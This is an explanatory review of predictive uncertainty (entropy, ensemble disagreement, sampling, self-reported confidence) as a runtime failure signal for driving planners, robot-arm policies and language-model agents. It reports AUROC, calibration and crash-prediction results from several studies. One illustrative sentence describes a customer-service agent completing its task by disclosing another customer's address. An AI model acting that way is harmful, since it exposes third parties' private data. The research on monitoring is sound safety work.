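# Predictive uncertainty as a runtime safety signal in self-driving cars, robots and language-model agents

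## What is predictive uncertainty, and how does a runtime monitor use it?

Predictive uncertainty measures how widely a machine-learning model's output spreads over the possible answers. A neural network that steers a car, moves a robot arm or operates software usually computes a probability for each of many candidate actions, and the machine carries out one of them, often the most likely. Uncertainty is low if almost all the probability is on one candidate and high if several candidates share it. Predictive uncertainty is appealing as a safety signal because it can be computed while the machine is still running, without knowing the right answer.

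A runtime monitor, the component that would use the signal, watches a system while it acts and can raise an alarm, stop the system or hand over control. Classic monitors check the world rather than the model. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot platform whose monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for whether a camera image shows a pedestrian, so a neural network has to supply the answer, and the monitor needs a way to tell when that answer is unreliable.

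Uncertainty is one candidate for that job. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of withholding an answer when confidence is too low to a rejection rule that Chow published in 1970. Researchers have since tried it on steering networks, robot arms and agents that run on large language models, with almost all of the work on agents dating from 2024 or later. The arithmetic is much the same in all three, but the numbers refer to different things.

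### The monitoring loop

An uncertainty monitor runs in a cycle. The system takes in an observation, such as a camera frame or a reply from a database, and the model turns it into a probability distribution over next actions. The monitor reduces the distribution to a single number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor intervenes, perhaps by braking, calling a person or making the system start again. Otherwise the machine carries on.

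Published monitors carry out these steps differently. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) derives the threshold from scores recorded while a simulated car drives normally, so setting it requires no examples of crashes. For robot arms, *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold that changes during a run. It is set by conformal prediction, a method that picks a threshold from held-out examples to cap a chosen error rate. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) estimates at every turn the chance that a team of language-model agents will succeed. When the estimate falls too low, the monitor deletes the latest round of messages or restarts the game.

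Monitors also differ in whether they run their check before or after an action, which limits what they can prevent. In the robot procedure of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, the arm executes an action before the check. The monitor can therefore cut short a failing attempt, but it can't prevent damage from a single movement. Barbi and colleagues compute their score while the agent is choosing its action, before the action takes effect.

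### What the probabilities range over

For a steering network, the candidates are angles. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) used a simulator that allows steering between 25 degrees left and 25 degrees right. They divided that range into 200 bins of a quarter of a degree, and their network gives each bin a probability. They also built a more traditional steering network, which outputs one angle without a distribution. To get a spread of angles from it, they had to run it many times with small random changes.

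The signals available to a monitor vary more among robot arms. Many arms now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compare four VLAs. OpenVLA divides movement into discrete tokens and gives each a probability, much as the steering network does with its bins. π0-FAST and UniVLA first compress a stretch of movement into a code and then predict the code's tokens, so a token's probability is not the probability of any particular motion. π0 generates continuous movements by flow matching and yields no token probabilities, so a monitor has to use something else, such as the network's internal activations.

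A language-model agent is a large language model with access to tools. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts calling a function, asking the user a question and reasoning without any outside interaction among its actions. The model writes each action one token, or word fragment, at a time, so its probability distribution covers the next token, not the next action. The monitor's designer therefore has to choose which tokens to score. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, score only the tokens of the committed action and leave out the reasoning before it. Barbi and colleagues use an even narrower selection. In a detective game they read the distribution only where the agent writes a suspect's identifier, and in a fishing game only where it names an amount of fish.

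Language models pose two further problems. First, Oh and colleagues note that most frontier models do not consistently expose their token probabilities, and Barbi and colleagues had to approximate the full distribution from the ten most likely tokens. Second, a model can be uncertain about wording but certain about the answer, as when it is split between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Lin and colleagues add that actions should be compared by their consequences in the task rather than by their meaning. Two bank transfers whose account numbers differ by one digit look almost identical but send money to different people.

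### Entropy

The usual way to reduce a distribution to one number is predictive entropy. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to a robot's four possible actions, the most likely action contributes 0.7 × 0.515, or about 0.36 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.33 bits. The total is about 1.36 bits. With four actions, entropy ranges from zero, when the model puts all the probability on one action, to 2 bits, when it gives each action a probability of 0.25.

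The maximum entropy depends on the number of options. It is about 7.6 bits for the car's 200 steering bins and 2 bits for the robot's four actions, so an entropy of 2 bits means maximum uncertainty for the robot but fairly little for the car. Some scores correct for this by dividing the entropy by its maximum, including one in Bouchard and Chauhan's comparison.

Entropy also depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are, as Senanayake (2024) observes in *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI*. This matters more for machines that move. A steering network split evenly between two neighbouring bins, a quarter of a degree apart, has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one split evenly between hard left and hard right, even though the first split makes no difference to the car and the second could steer it off the road.

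### Splitting the total by disagreement

High entropy can arise for two reasons that call for different responses. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more training data. It comes from sensor noise, for example, or from a junction where left and right are equally good. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as how to drive on snow. A single predicted distribution does not show which kind is present. Comparing several models trained on the same data can give an indication, because their predictions tend to agree where the data were plentiful and diverge where they were sparse.

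The standard split works on an ensemble. Average the members' distributions and compute the entropy of the average; this is the total. Then compute each member's own entropy and average those; this is the aleatoric part. What is left over is the epistemic part, which information theory calls mutual information:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + mutual information

In information theory, the last term is how much the uncertainty about the answer would shrink if we knew which model's parameters were right (*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2025).

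Suppose two models assign probabilities to going left or right. One gives (0.95, 0.05) and the other gives (0.05, 0.95). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is only about 0.29 bits, and the remaining 0.71 bits or so comes from disagreement between them. If both models instead give (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. A monitor that uses only total entropy can't distinguish the first case, where the models have learned contradictory things about the situation, from the second, where both give the options equal probability, which may be harmless.

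Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention rather than a fact about the data, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the type of model and its inputs. They also report a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information can understate disagreement when each ensemble member is itself uncertain. For example, if one model assigns four actions the probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and another assigns them (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4), the models put most of their probability on entirely different actions, yet the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits out of a total uncertainty of 2 bits.

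A more basic difficulty with language models is that a deployed model is normally a single set of parameters, so there are no other members to disagree with it. The epistemic term is then formally zero because, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, a single probabilistic model is treated as knowing the true distribution exactly. Lin and colleagues point out that all the entropy then counts as noise in the task, including the part that comes from missing knowledge. This matters because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. An agent has reason to ask the user when a request is ambiguous, but to look up the answer or pass the decision on when it lacks a fact. The distinction is also less clear for agents because an unreliable tool's answers are noise to the agent, yet it can sometimes reduce that noise by querying the tool again.

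### Other scores

When the output is a number, such as a steering angle, the monitor can use variance instead of entropy as its uncertainty score. Grewal and colleagues compute the variance across a set of predictions, which they obtain in two ways. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the network from different random starts and collects a prediction from each. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly on the same image, switching off randomly chosen units each time. Ensembles need more computation, since every member must be trained separately and run on each input, but Gillis and Trappenberg rate them higher. Separately trained networks arrive at different solutions, while dropout samples are all variations on one. The computation for dropout is manageable. Michelmore and colleagues ran 128 passes per image on a desktop computer and kept up with a simulator sending six frames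 a second.

Variance reflects how far apart the predictions are. A split between neighbouring steering bins has a variance of about 0.016 square degrees, while a split between hard left and hard right has a variance of 625. If each ensemble member outputs a variance as well as a mean, the total variance is the average of the members' variances (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of their means (the epistemic part). According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the epistemic part roughly tracks mutual information when each model's distribution is close to a bell curve of constant width. The two diverge when a distribution has several peaks, as it does for a robot that can go round an obstacle on either side.

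A monitor can estimate uncertainty without access to the model's probabilities by running the model again with some randomness and checking whether it does the same thing. Bouchard and Chauhan sample three extra trajectories per task, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one run. They compare each with the original by the first action, the set of tools used, the order of the actions, or a second language model's judgment of whether both runs reached the same outcome. Oh and colleagues consider the extra computation prohibitive for long tasks. Comparing whole runs also requires a copy of the environment where the extra runs can do no damage, so at run time a monitor may have to resample only the next action.

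Self-reported confidence takes the least computation of these methods. Bouchard and Chauhan show the model its own transcript and ask whether the task succeeded. The score is either the probability the model gives to the word "True" or a percentage it writes out. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this method adds almost no computation and works with any model, but say it lacks a theoretical basis.

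Some monitors add a second model trained to predict failure. Barbi and colleagues feed entropy, two related statistics and the turn number into a small classifier trained on games with known results. The output of such a predictor is no longer raw uncertainty. If it works well, that is partly because of the labelled failures it was trained on, and comparisons between domains have to separate the effect of that training from the effect of the uncertainty signal.

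### How to tell whether a score is any good

A monitor must first of all rank failures above successes. AUROC measures how well it does this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. AUROC covers all thresholds, which is convenient for comparing scores, but an operator has to pick a single threshold.

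At a chosen threshold, recall is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are failures. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail, and the monitor raises 20 alarms, 8 of them on failing runs. Recall is 80% and precision is 40%. If only 1 run in 1,000 fails and the monitor is just as good at telling failing runs from successful ones, recall stays at 80%, but precision drops to about 0.6%, or about 170 alarms for every failure caught. AUROC does not change. A monitor for a car that seldom crashes can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still raise too many false alarms for anyone to keep using it.

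Run length can also make a score seem better at detecting failures than it is. In the simulated LIBERO benchmark for robot arms, a run ends when the robot completes the task, while failed runs continue until time is up. Any score that merely grows with time would therefore look like a good failure detector. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues remove this effect by cutting every run of a task to the length of the shortest run.

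Calibration, which is separate from ranking, is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the cases given 80% confidence succeed. To compute expected calibration error, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. The result depends on the choice of bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method scores best. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. Both measures need a probability of success, so raw entropy must be converted into one before either can be used.

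Four runs are enough to show ranking and calibration coming apart. Each score here is a stated probability of success.

| Run | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | success | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | failure | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 4 | failure | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Score A ranks the runs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. A monitor that intervenes below 0.975 stops both failures and neither success. But A's average confidence is 0.975 and only half the runs succeed, so its calibration error is 0.475 when all four runs are in one bin. Score B is perfectly calibrated, with an error of zero, but it is useless to a monitor because it gives every run the same confidence, which makes its AUROC 0.5. B also has the better Brier score, at 0.25 against about 0.47 for A. I would still rather start from A for a monitor, because rescaling its scores can correct the calibration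 without changing their order, while no rescaling of B can separate failures from successes.

### Errors, task failures and unsafe actions

All of these measures except the threshold depend on a label for what went wrong, and researchers apply that label to different events. An error is a single incorrect output, such as a misread sign or a wrong argument in a function call. A task failure means the system did not achieve its assigned goal, whether or not harm resulted. An unsafe action causes or risks harm, or breaks a safety rule, whether or not the task succeeds.

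Prediction errors, task failures and unsafe outcomes don't always occur together. A robot arm that drops a sponge short of the sink has failed at its task but caused no harm. A customer-service agent that resolves a complaint by disclosing another customer's address has completed its task but acted unsafely. A misread sign may lead to neither task failure nor danger if the next frame corrects the error. But for a car whose only task is to keep to its lane, leaving the road is both a task failure and a danger.

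Uncertainty need not track any of the three. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe a robot that has learned from people who idly opened and closed the gripper while the arm was moving empty. Its distribution over gripper actions will be wide when the arm is empty, but what the gripper does then doesn't affect the result. Similarly, Ferreira and colleagues stress that data unlike the training set are not always dangerous and that familiar data are not always safe.

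Reliable confidence figures for single steps do not guarantee a reliable figure for the whole task. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin-flip example. An agent takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and reports a confidence of 0.5 for each, so it is perfectly calibrated step by step. Multiplying the two figures gives a 25% chance that both steps succeed. But if both steps depend on the same coin, the true chance is 50% when both need heads, and zero when one needs heads and the other needs tails.

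The experiments in the three domains use different labels. Michelmore and colleagues drew a straight line from the car at the predicted angle, covering about three seconds of travel, and marked the image "unsafe" if the line left the road. Bouchard and Chauhan take their labels from benchmarks that check an agent's final state, its replies or its required actions. In LIBERO, a run counts as a success if the robot finishes before the time limit, even if its arm knocks over a glass on the way.

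## Does uncertainty warn of crashes in self-driving cars?

When a simulated car only has to stay in its lane, uncertainty tends to rise a few seconds before the car leaves the road. There is less evidence from driving in traffic, and it is much less favourable.

### The first crash predictions

In 2018 Michelmore and colleagues had their steering networks drive laps of a track in the Udacity driving simulator at about 15 miles per hour and recorded the uncertainty before each crash. For the network that chooses among 200 steering bins, they compared predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, all computed from 128 dropout passes. The variation ratio is the share of passes whose top choice differs from the most common one. For the network that outputs a single angle, the only available measure was the variance across passes.

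On 200 images that the researchers labelled safe or unsafe by hand, mutual information best predicted a bad steering angle, with an AUROC of 0.77. The variance of the single-angle network had an AUROC of 0.64. To test crash prediction, the researchers compared the uncertainty one to six seconds before each crash with the uncertainty before moments of normal driving. Mutual information again performed best, and it was most predictive three seconds before a crash. At the threshold they chose, it flagged 73% of crashes and 28% of the normal moments.

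Mutual information may have done better than entropy because it leaves out spread that all the passes share. Much of that shared spread was probably harmless. This network picked the exact steering bin only 67% of the time, but its misses were often just a few bins away, where the car would steer almost the same.

The result was promising but preliminary. Michelmore and colleagues do not state how many crashes they recorded, and they give timings for only the first five, in which mutual information first crossed the threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before impact. They chose the threshold using the same data that produced the 73% and 28% figures, so they did not test it on new crashes. The 28% false positive rate would be a serious problem in use. At six frames a second, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms per minute of normal driving, in a car that crashed at most about once a lap.

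A follow-up, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019), tested whether such a signal could stop a car in time. It describes a car that meets an obstacle and could swerve left or right equally well. A controller that averages the two options will drive straight into the obstacle, so a wide distribution signals danger here even though both options are safe.

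They placed a car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their monitor measured how much of the network's probability lay close to the chosen steering angle. It slowed the car and alerted the operator when that share fell below 70%, and braked and handed over control when it fell below 60%. High mutual information also slowed the car. In unfamiliar conditions, the estimated chance of staying safe rose from 0 to 90% (±5 points). In the conditions the network had trained on, the monitor never stopped the car. The researchers set their thresholds after seeing uncertainty spike on earlier approaches to the obstacle, so they showed that a tuned monitor can catch a hazard its designers already know about, which is easier than catching a new one.

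### Ensembles against 265 failures

Grewal and colleagues ran a much larger test in the Udacity simulator. Their car used DAVE-2, a steering network designed by NVIDIA, and drove at a constant 30 miles per hour. They trained the network only on sunny images, then tested the monitors on three sets of runs. The first set had extreme weather and lighting, such as snow at night, and the second had milder rain, fog or snow. The third had sunny weather, but the researchers had deliberately put faults in the networks. Across the three sets, the car left the track 265 times, and each departure counted as a failure.

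To set the threshold, they recorded uncertainty scores while a fault-free network drove in sunny weather. They cut the recording into short windows, kept the highest score in each, and fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with a long right tail, to those maxima. The threshold is the score that normal driving should rarely exceed, for example in one window in a thousand. The researchers then checked whether the monitor raised an alarm one, two or three seconds before each failure. Earlier work in the same simulator had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at that speed.

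They summarised precision P and recall R in a single number, the F3 score:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

The formula weights recall far more heavily than precision, on the grounds that a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. The table gives percentages averaged over the three warning times. SelfOracle and ThirdEye are earlier monitors used as baselines.

| Monitor | F3, extreme weather | F3, moderate weather | F3, faulty networks | F3, average | Precision, average | Recall, average |
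|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 78 | 94 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 37 | 92 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 60 | 79 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | 24 | 88 |

Ensembles averaged 90 to 94, depending on their size, and the best dropout monitors averaged 73 to 76. Dropout caught nearly as many failures as the ensembles but raised far more false alarms, and running more passes did not help.

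SelfOracle monitors only the camera images, not the steering network. It trains a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild normal images, and treats a badly rebuilt image as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. This works well in extreme weather, which changes how the images look, but poorly when the steering network is at fault, because the autoencoder can easily rebuild the familiar sunny images. ThirdEye uses maps of the image regions that influence the steering network's output. It caught most failures of the faulty networks but raised many false alarms in bad weather. Ensembles did well in all three sets of runs. This is the study's best argument for uncertainty, which can respond to both unfamiliar scenes and badly trained models.

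Ensembles were also fast. Five models took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle, and 50 models took 17.7. Each network was small, at about 4.7 megabytes, so an ensemble of large modern planners would need much more computation.

Some of Grewal and colleagues' conclusions are stronger than their detailed results. They write in their abstract that ensembles detected most misbehaviours without any false alarms, even with relatively few models. The five-model ensemble did so for faulty networks and, up to two seconds ahead, in moderate weather. In extreme weather it caught every failure, but its precision was only 42%, so more than half of its alarms were false. Its F3 score there was still 87 because F3 penalises false alarms lightly. They also conclude that ensembles beat both baselines under all conditions, but SelfOracle scored 92 in extreme weather, ahead of the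 five- and ten-model ensembles.

The 50-model ensemble was worse at predicting failures further in advance. Its average F3 was 100 one second before failure and 84 three seconds before. The drop came from moderate weather and faulty networks. In moderate weather, the five-model ensemble's recall was 100% at one second and 70% at three. There was no drop in extreme weather, perhaps because the ensemble was reacting more to the weather, which lasted the whole lap, than to any mistake the car was about to make.

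However, the researchers used crashes to choose how strict the threshold should be. They tried five settings, from one expected false alarm in 20 windows to one in 100,000, and reported each monitor's results at the setting where it scored best on the failures. An operator without crash data would have to guess that setting, though the ensembles did well at all five.

### Why lane-keeping is a favourable test

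On an empty track there is usually roughly one right steering angle, so if the members of an ensemble disagree widely, some of them must be wrong. But in traffic, a planner may be uncertain whether to overtake a cyclist or wait behind when either would be safe. In *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026), a model simulates traffic by choosing movements from a fixed vocabulary, and its entropy rises in complex, interactive phases, when several movements are plausible. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever this entropy passed a threshold would do so at busy junctions whether or not anyone was in danger.

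Lane-keeping also has only one kind of failure, which bad steering causes directly. In a city, a car can steer perfectly and still hit someone its cameras missed.

The failures were also easier to detect than most. Snow at night looks very different from the sunny training images, so the predictions of an ensemble's models are likely to differ. Failures were also common in the test runs, which made precision higher than it would be for a car that rarely crashes.

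Grewal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one driving system in one simulator, and they expect that urban driving would require changes to the method. Their results do not show whether the alarms would work on a physical car.

### Planners that drive in traffic

Newer driving networks take in several camera views, track other road users and the road layout, and plan a path for the next few seconds, rather than only steering. The published tests of monitors for these networks use research planners, in simulators or on recorded drives, rather than a company's production system.

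*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) studied one such planner, VAD, on recorded drives. Small networks were trained to predict when VAD's planned path would differ from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds. A monitor that used VAD's internal planning features reached an AUROC of 0.868. A second monitor, which used only the car's own motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path, reached 0.924, and adding the internal features did not help. For LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images, a monitor using the finished map also outperformed one using internal features (0.825 versus 0.780).

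Advani and colleagues trained their monitors on labelled errors and did not test entropy or ensembles. The 0.924 is still a useful standard of comparison. Anyone proposing an entropy monitor for a planner should show that it adds something to the planned path and the car's speed, which take almost no extra computation to obtain.

Novelty, the audit's closest equivalent to an uncertainty score, measures how unusual the network's internal features are compared with those from training. It was useful for LaneSegNet, at 0.729, but close to guessing for VAD, at 0.500 for camera features and 0.526 for features that represent the scene from above. The label in the VAD test also counted planned collisions. The VAD result suggests that ensemble disagreement may also perform poorly, since it too responds to unfamiliar inputs. But the test drives came from the same dataset as the training drives, so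 there may have been little novelty to detect.

A plan with a large path error can also be safe. For example, a planner that brakes a second earlier than the human did may end up several metres behind the human's position without causing any danger. Such differences in timing were common. Three seconds ahead, 79% of the planned positions were more than a metre too far forward or back, while only about 32% were more than a metre off to the side. When Advani and colleagues instead tried to predict which plans would pass within a metre of another road user, the AUROC was about 0.70 for both the internal features and the planned path. Some of the higher scores come simply from recognising turns. The driving command alone predicted large heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, but on sharply curved paths all the monitors were near chance.

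### Tests in which the car follows its own plan

The audit was open-loop, so VAD made plans for recorded scenes but never carried them out. In a closed-loop test, the car executes each plan. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) explains that each action then changes what the car sees next, so small planning errors can accumulate, and that planners with good open-loop results still collide in interactive scenes.

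Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors in closed loop on three planners in CARLA. The monitors were meant to predict collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route up to two seconds ahead. Their own monitor, trained on recorded failures to detect warning signs in the planner's internal features, had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.87. They did not test entropy, but a score based on how much the planner's recent plans and controls had changed from moment to moment reached 0.72 to 0.81. This score is related to uncertainty because a planner that rates two options about equally may switch back and forth between them.

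Even the trained monitor missed many failures at a tolerable alarm rate. With the threshold set so that 5% of safe frames trigger an alarm, or three minutes in every hour of safe driving, it warned before 50% of failures on one planner and 71 to 73% on the other two. The average lead time was 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, counting missed failures as zero.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tests entropy directly in closed loop, as one of several baselines for a new safety system. The planner, SparseDriveV2, scores many candidate paths and picks one. A monitor computes the entropy of those scores and the margin between them, and signals the car to slow down if these values indicate uncertainty for three updates in a row. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 40 routes in CARLA and tested it on 160 others, half of which had unusual events or obstacles.

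The monitor lowered the planner's success rate, the share of routes completed with no collision, traffic violation or timeout, from 63.8% to 46.3%. The driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, barely changed, from 66.7 to 67.6. A car that avoids some infractions but often stops and runs out of time would produce this pattern. On the unusual routes, where a warning should be most useful, the success rate fell from 52.5% to 32.5% and the driving score from 63.1 to 60.7.

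Part of the loss comes from braking itself, because a monitor that brakes whenever the car gets too close to another road user also reduced success, to 55.6%. But it did better than the entropy monitor on both measures, with a driving score of 69.5. The test may also have hidden some correct alarms, because the car slowed down only if a separate check rated the slower plan above the original. The researchers drove each route only once, so small differences such as the one in the overall driving score mean little.

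One of the recorded runs shows how an entropy monitor can miss a crash. The monitor intervened only if the planner's scores looked uncertain for three updates in a row. They never did, and the car hit a pedestrian standing in the lane. Entropy would be low if the planner had failed to register the pedestrian, since driving on would then look clearly best. The researchers do not establish that this happened, but overconfidence is a known weakness of such planners. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows examples of planners steering confidently towards areas where a car cannot drive. With the monitor that measured distances and ignored the planner's confidence, the car completed the same route without a collision.

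## Does uncertainty warn of failures in robot manipulation?

How well uncertainty warns of a robot arm's failures depends on which uncertainty the monitor measures. The entropy of a vision-language-action (VLA) model's action tokens, the closest counterpart to the entropy of a car's steering bins, distinguishes failed runs from successful ones little better than guessing. Disagreement among several sampled actions and predictors trained on runs with known outcomes both do better. In nearly all of these experiments, "failure" means the robot did not complete its task in time, whether or not it did any harm.

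### How the policy's output limits the monitor

When a policy outputs movements as tokens, as OpenVLA does, a monitor can calculate entropy from the token probabilities already computed to move the arm, with almost no extra computation.

A flow-matching policy such as π0 starts from random numbers, called noise. Given the camera images and the instruction, the network computes a velocity, the direction in which to shift those numbers. After several small shifts, the numbers become an action chunk, a short sequence of upcoming movements. Diffusion policies work similarly, removing a little noise at each step. Different starting noise can lead to a different chunk, so the policy defines a probability distribution over chunks, but it never computes the probabilities. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that computing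 them requires solving an additional equation, which takes too much computation to be practical for high-dimensional actions. The usual substitute is to generate several chunks from different noise and measure how much they vary.

Some policies offer no alternative actions to compare. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, computes a single continuous chunk of actions per observation with no randomness, as Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) note in *SentryVLA*. A monitor for such a policy has to examine the network's internal activations or alter the network itself.

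### Token entropy compared with other scores

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) compared all of these approaches in *SAFE*. They ran OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, with 50 runs per task. They also ran a reimplementation of π0 on SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robot set-ups, with four tasks for each.

The researchers set aside three of the ten LIBERO tasks, and one of the four tasks for each SimplerEnv robot, as "unseen" tasks. They trained and tuned their detectors on the remaining tasks, and repeated the experiment with three random splits. The table gives the AUROC on unseen tasks. Dashes mark scores that cannot be computed from a policy's output.

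| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.50 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.54 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.53 | 0.63 | – | – | 0.58 |
| Least likely token | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – | 0.62 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of clusters among ten samples | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
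| Feature distance to past runs | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| SAFE detector | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Average token entropy did even worse on the seen tasks, at 0.45 for OpenVLA and 0.51 for π0-FAST. The 0.45 means that OpenVLA's failed runs tended to have slightly lower entropy than its successful ones. The averages in the table cover two settings for the token scores and four for the rest, but on the two policies that have tokens, the variance of sampled actions still averages 0.70, compared with 0.54 for average token entropy.

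The last two rows use the VLA's internal features rather than its uncertainty. Feature distance measures whether the current activations are closer to those stored from failed runs or from successful ones. The SAFE detector is a small neural network trained on the same activations to output a failure score. Both methods need examples of failed runs, so their lead over entropy comes partly from this extra information.

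The policies also failed in different ways, which may explain some of the differences between columns. In most of OpenVLA's failed runs, the robot froze or shook around one position partway through the task. A policy can have low uncertainty while it repeatedly selects actions that keep the robot still. π0-FAST's actions typically became unstable, and the arm moved into odd positions outside the camera's view. Sampled actions should vary more when a policy is unstable, and the sampling scores were indeed higher for π0-FAST.

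However, sampling several actions slows the models down. On a single consumer graphics card, π0 took 1.52 times as long to generate ten actions as to generate one, and π0-FAST took 2.21 times as long. The SAFE detector added less than a millisecond. Gu and colleagues conclude that sampling is impractical for real robots, which seems too strong for π0, since a 52% delay might be acceptable in a slow task.

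None of the scores detected failures well on a real robot. The researchers ran π0-FAST on a Franka arm and collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as unfolding a cloth. No method exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on unseen tasks. In two failed runs shown as examples, the SAFE detector raised its alarm after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

A separate test in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the result for token entropy. On OpenVLA in LIBERO-10, average and highest token entropy detected failures about as well as guessing. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, was between 0.49 and 0.52, and guessing scores 0.5.

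### Training on outcomes

Gu and colleagues' result could mean that action probabilities contain little information about failure, or that averaging them into one number throws the information away. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation. They kept the probabilities and trained a small recurrent network, which reads a run step by step, to turn them into an estimated chance of success. The method works as follows:

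1. Run the policy many times and label each run 1 for success or 0 for failure.
2. At each step of a run, feed the network the action probabilities so far and have it predict the chance of success.
3. At the last step, adjust the network so that its prediction moves towards the actual outcome.
4. At every earlier step, move the prediction towards the one made a step later. An older copy of the network supplies this target, which keeps training stable.
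5. Repeat until the predictions settle.

In symbols, if f(hₜ) is the prediction from the history up to step t, f⁻ is the older copy and y is the outcome, training minimises

Σ (f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

where the sum runs over every step before the last step, T. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. The usual alternative pushes the prediction at every step towards the final outcome. Suppose a robot carries a pot correctly for 80 steps and then drops it. The usual method teaches the network that step 20 of this run was a failure. Temporal-difference learning teaches it to predict at step 20 roughly what it predicts at step 21, which still looks like a run that normally succeeds.

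To justify the method, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues extend the Brier score to predictions made during a run and prove that the predictor with the best possible score is the policy's value function. Temporal-difference learning estimates this function, which, for a task that either succeeds or fails, is the probability of eventual success given everything observed so far.

The next table gives their AUROC on unseen tasks. The last column shows the score of the best of five detectors that use the VLA's internal features.

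| Policy and setting | Average token entropy | Probabilities, usual training | Probabilities, temporal-difference training | Best internal-feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

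The trained predictor matches or beats the internal-feature detectors on two of the five rows. It is useful for commercial models that expose their action probabilities but not their internal activations.

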